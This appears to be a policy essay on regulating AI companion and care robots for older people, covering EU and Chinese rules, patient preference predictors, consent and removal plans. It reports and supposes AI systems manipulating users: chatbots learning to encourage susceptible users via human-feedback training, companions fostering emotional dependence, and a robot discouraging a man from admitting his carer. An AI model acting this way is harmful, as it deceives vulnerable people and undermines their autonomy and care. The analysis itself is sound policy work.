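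In its non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the European Commission interprets the ban on manipulative AI as covering manipulation that nobody intended. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn approval when developers train it on human feedback. This happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments, where a chatbot learned to encourage susceptible users. Under the guidelines, incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

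The Commission says a companion app could break the rules if it makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour that may lead to suicide. An assistive robot could also break them if it forces older people into activities against their free choice and seriously damages their mental health. It considers a companion that uses a human-like manner to keep people engaged lawful under these bans if it is unlikely to cause serious harm, including unhealthy attachment and dependency.

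Most cases in care fall between those examples. If the bus driver's robot told him it would miss him and he renewed for another year, the statement would be false and might well have changed his decision, but the harm would be small. If it discouraged him from opening the door to the carer and he lost weight, the harm could be significant. The Commission counts effects that last or build up, and accepts that a harm that is minor for most people may be significant for an older or disabled person. In principle, significant harm could include a gradual loss of ability, but someone would still need plausible evidence that the system's techniques, rather than his disease, were likely to cause it.

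The Commission does not treat loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely, although manipulating a lonely person may still break Article 5(1)(a). Age does count, but in its guidelines the Commission mostly connects it with declining cognition and difficulty with technology. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities may therefore not cover a mentally sharp widow who hasn't had a visitor for a month, even though it seems intended for people like her.

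Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, so the daughter could complain on her father's behalf. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

### China's rules on companions

China's interim measures on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service and question-answering tools that don't do this are outside their scope. A talking companion for the bus driver would probably be covered, but a robot that only dressed him would not.

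China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services, translated into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), go further than European law on dependence. Providers may not cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service. The second rule covers the provider's aims, so a regulator could enforce it before anyone is harmed. It comes closer than any other rule in either body of law to banning influence incentives.

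Under the final rules, older users get guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help. The draft rules in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) would have done more for them by banning services that simulate an older user's relatives. If the ban had extended to invented relatives, it could have kept artificial grandchildren like Hyodol off the Chinese market. The final rules ban virtual relatives only for minors and encourage providers to expand companionship for older people.

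Regulators also dropped an explicit duty to measure dependence. The draft, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described it, required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence while protecting their privacy. Under the final rules, providers must be able to warn of excessive dependence and, when they notice signs of it, remind users that the content comes from AI. They must also prompt users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.

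Neither reminder would help the bus driver much. He could talk to his robot for ten minutes, twenty times a day, and never reach two hours at a stretch. If he already knows that it is a machine, he doesn't need to be told again. The rule on leaving is more useful. When a user asks to stop, by voice or otherwise, the service must stop promptly and may not keep talking to persuade the user to stay.

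*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) criticises the measures because they identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and proposes considering people's mental condition too. That would suit care, where an 85-year-old may need no special protection and a 60-year-old with early dementia may need a lot. The fines are light, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan for cases that harm someone's life or health. But the authorities can order a provider to stop the service, which would cost a large company far more.

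### Software that predicts what a patient would want

If the bus driver loses the capacity to decide about his treatment, his daughter may have to work out what he would have chosen. In a 2006 review, Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates, such as relatives, correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences only 68 percent of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, software that would estimate a patient's wishes from the known wishes of similar people. Critics objected that such statistics ignore the patient's own reasons and values.

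Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) tried to meet that objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They propose adapting a language model to one patient's own material, such as his past treatment decisions and writings, so that it learns from him rather than from people like him. But what people write to friends may be weak evidence of what they want from doctors, and even a correct prediction is not a decision the patient made.

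An assistive system could distort such a predictor. Suppose the bus driver writes ten letters a year but talks to his robot 40 times a day, close to the average for ElliQ in the early pilots. The robot would record about 14,600 exchanges a year, far more than the ten letters. If it often said how nice it was for the two of them to be at home, and he usually agreed, the predictor might rank staying at home above everything else he cared about. A doctor could then mistake remarks he had made mostly to be agreeable for his lifelong view.

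Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the problem. Developers would probably test the predictor by asking people questions while they still had capacity and comparing its predictions with their answers. If the robot had shaped both the training data and the answers, the predictions would match the answers very well. A high score would show that the predictor could predict what he said last month, which may be what the daughter wants to know, but not what he would have said without the robot.

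One safeguard is to date all the material on the patient and build two predictors, one from the material that predates the robot and one from all of it. If both predict that he would refuse a feeding tube, the robot's influence hardly matters for that decision. If their predictions differ, his daughter has a reason to look at what changed. The predictor built from the earlier material isn't automatically right, since he may have learned something from two years of illness, and that material doesn't cover circumstances that arose later.

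The company that supplies the companion shouldn't also supply the predictor unless someone independent can inspect both, because the company would profit from predictions that favoured keeping the device. Under the Chinese measures, providers generally need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, and users can copy or delete their chat history. A similar rule elsewhere would let the bus driver decide, while he still can, whether his chats with a robot should ever be used as evidence of his wishes in hospital.

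### Consent that continues after the first day

Older people seldom get a useful chance to say no. In *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (2022), Berridge, Porwal and colleagues asked 825 American adults, average age 64, to imagine a relative or friend using technology to look after them. The participants rated five ways of keeping control, none of which was a standard feature of such products.

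| Option | Rated it very or extremely important |
|---|---|
| Pausing the technology when they want privacy | 94% |
| Controlling when a video-calling robot is switched on | 88% |
| Trying the technology before deciding to keep it | 84% |
| Occasional reminders of what it collects | 76% |
| Being asked whether they have changed their mind | 67% |

These respondents were whiter, better educated and more at ease with computers than Americans overall, so the percentages may not hold for everyone. But about a quarter of them reported memory problems, and the researchers found no clear sign that this group cared less about control. Many respondents were also comfortable with quite intrusive monitoring. For example, 58 percent would accept a relative or friend recording audio in their home to detect changes in their brain health, so wanting to be able to pause a device does not necessarily mean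 rejecting it.

Families can make refusal harder. Berridge and colleagues describe an earlier study of people who received Meals on Wheels and their adult children. The children liked remote monitoring more than their parents did, and most underestimated how well their parents understood it. The children also expected to involve their parents very little in the decision. If a daughter has already ordered the robot and asks, "You don't mind, do you, Dad?", he will probably say he doesn't.

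A better procedure for the bus driver would begin before the robot arrives. Someone other than the supplier could ask him what he enjoys about his evenings, whom he would like to see more of, and what would make him want the robot gone. That person should record his answers in his own words, with the date. They could also ask him whose view should count if he later feels differently. He might say, "If I like it, let me have it," and his daughter would then have his permission to rely on his later wishes.

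The next step is a trial with an end date. It should be long enough for him to get past the first irritation, which took one of the Osaka women about a month, and short enough that giving the robot back isn't yet a serious loss. Six weeks might work. The carer keeps coming throughout, because the family can't test whether he likes the robot and whether he can manage without her at the same time. When the trial ends, the robot should stay only if he says yes.

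Consent given then shouldn't last forever. The experts whose advice shaped the survey recommended treating consent as a process, with repeated chances to try a technology, decline it and try again. A review after three months and then every six months would fit that advice, with an extra one after a fall, a hospital stay or a major software update. The reviewer could read him his first answers and ask what has changed and whether he feels watched. One of the women Nagata and colleagues followed sometimes felt watched, though she still wanted to keep her robot.

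Before a council ends a man's evening care visits and relies on his robot instead, he needs a chance to try each on its own. For two weeks he could have the carer at supper without the robot, and for the next two the robot without the carer, with a neighbour checking that he has eaten. The choice he makes after that will be better evidence of what he wants than his reply to "Are you managing all right with the robot?", and the trial will also show whether he eats without the carer there. The council should keep the carer's place open for a while afterwards, in case he finds that a month without the carer is different from a fortnight.

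### Planning for the end

Users eventually lose every device, and often they have no say in when, because the subscription lapses, the hardware fails or the company closes. In December 2024 the American firm Embodied told families that it was shutting down and that Moxie, its talking robot for children, would probably stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Chinese providers must now give notice, where they can, before ending a service, but the measures set no minimum notice period and don't require providers to help users find a replacement.

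The family should therefore agree on a removal plan before the robot comes, when nobody is upset. The plan should cover who will tell the bus driver, what will replace the robot's useful functions, and who will visit in the first weeks. If an identical robot replaces a broken one, someone should transfer its settings and history, including any day counter. In the study by Nagata and colleagues, a reset day counter confused one woman. Another woman had delusions that an animal was persecuting her, and she sometimes blamed it when the robot stopped speaking. An unexplained silence could be worse for someone like her than a planned goodbye.

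A planned removal can be gradual. The robot might first go silent at mealtimes, then in the evenings, while someone who knows him watches how he responds. His fall alarm and medication reminders should continue on another device from the first day. But if he asks for the robot to go, it should be switched off that afternoon, without a gradual withdrawal, and kept in a cupboard in case he changes his mind.

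### When others think he is wrong

Checks like these can lead professionals to never accept a yes. If the bus driver says in March, June and December that he wants the robot, and each time a professional asks whether he is really sure, he will reasonably conclude that they will only accept a no. People with speech difficulties or dementia are already often questioned this way. Some learn to say whatever ends the conversation, so checks meant to protect them make their stated wishes less reliable.

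Even if the robot created the man's attachment to it, taking the robot away would still hurt him. The people who doubt his stated wishes may also have interests of their own. His daughter may feel humiliated that her father says goodnight to a machine. The council may raise concerns about dependence because it doesn't want to pay to renew the subscription.

Believing him too easily is also risky, mainly when the decision would remove human help. If he stopped cooking, nobody would notice for weeks, and he might still tell everyone, truthfully, that he was happy with the robot. When there is doubt, it is usually sensible to let him have what he has asked for and keep the other option open. If he prefers to eat with the robot, the carer could come on two evenings a week instead of seven for the first eight weeks. He may not want some of those 16 visits, but without them he could lose a stone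 by spring before anyone noticed.

A man's refusal of a device deserves more deference than his request to give up a human helper, because refusing a sensor normally leaves his other help as it was. His daughter may worry about falls, and the risk may be real. But if he understands the risk and would rather take it than have a microphone in his bedroom, she shouldn't install one and hope he forgets.

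He may still send the carer away after he has tried both arrangements and understood the risks. If he has capacity, the council can't make him accept her, and it should tell him how to get her back. If he lacks capacity and is losing weight, those deciding for him may have good reason to insist that someone sees him eat. That is no reason to take away the robot, which can stay on the table while he eats.
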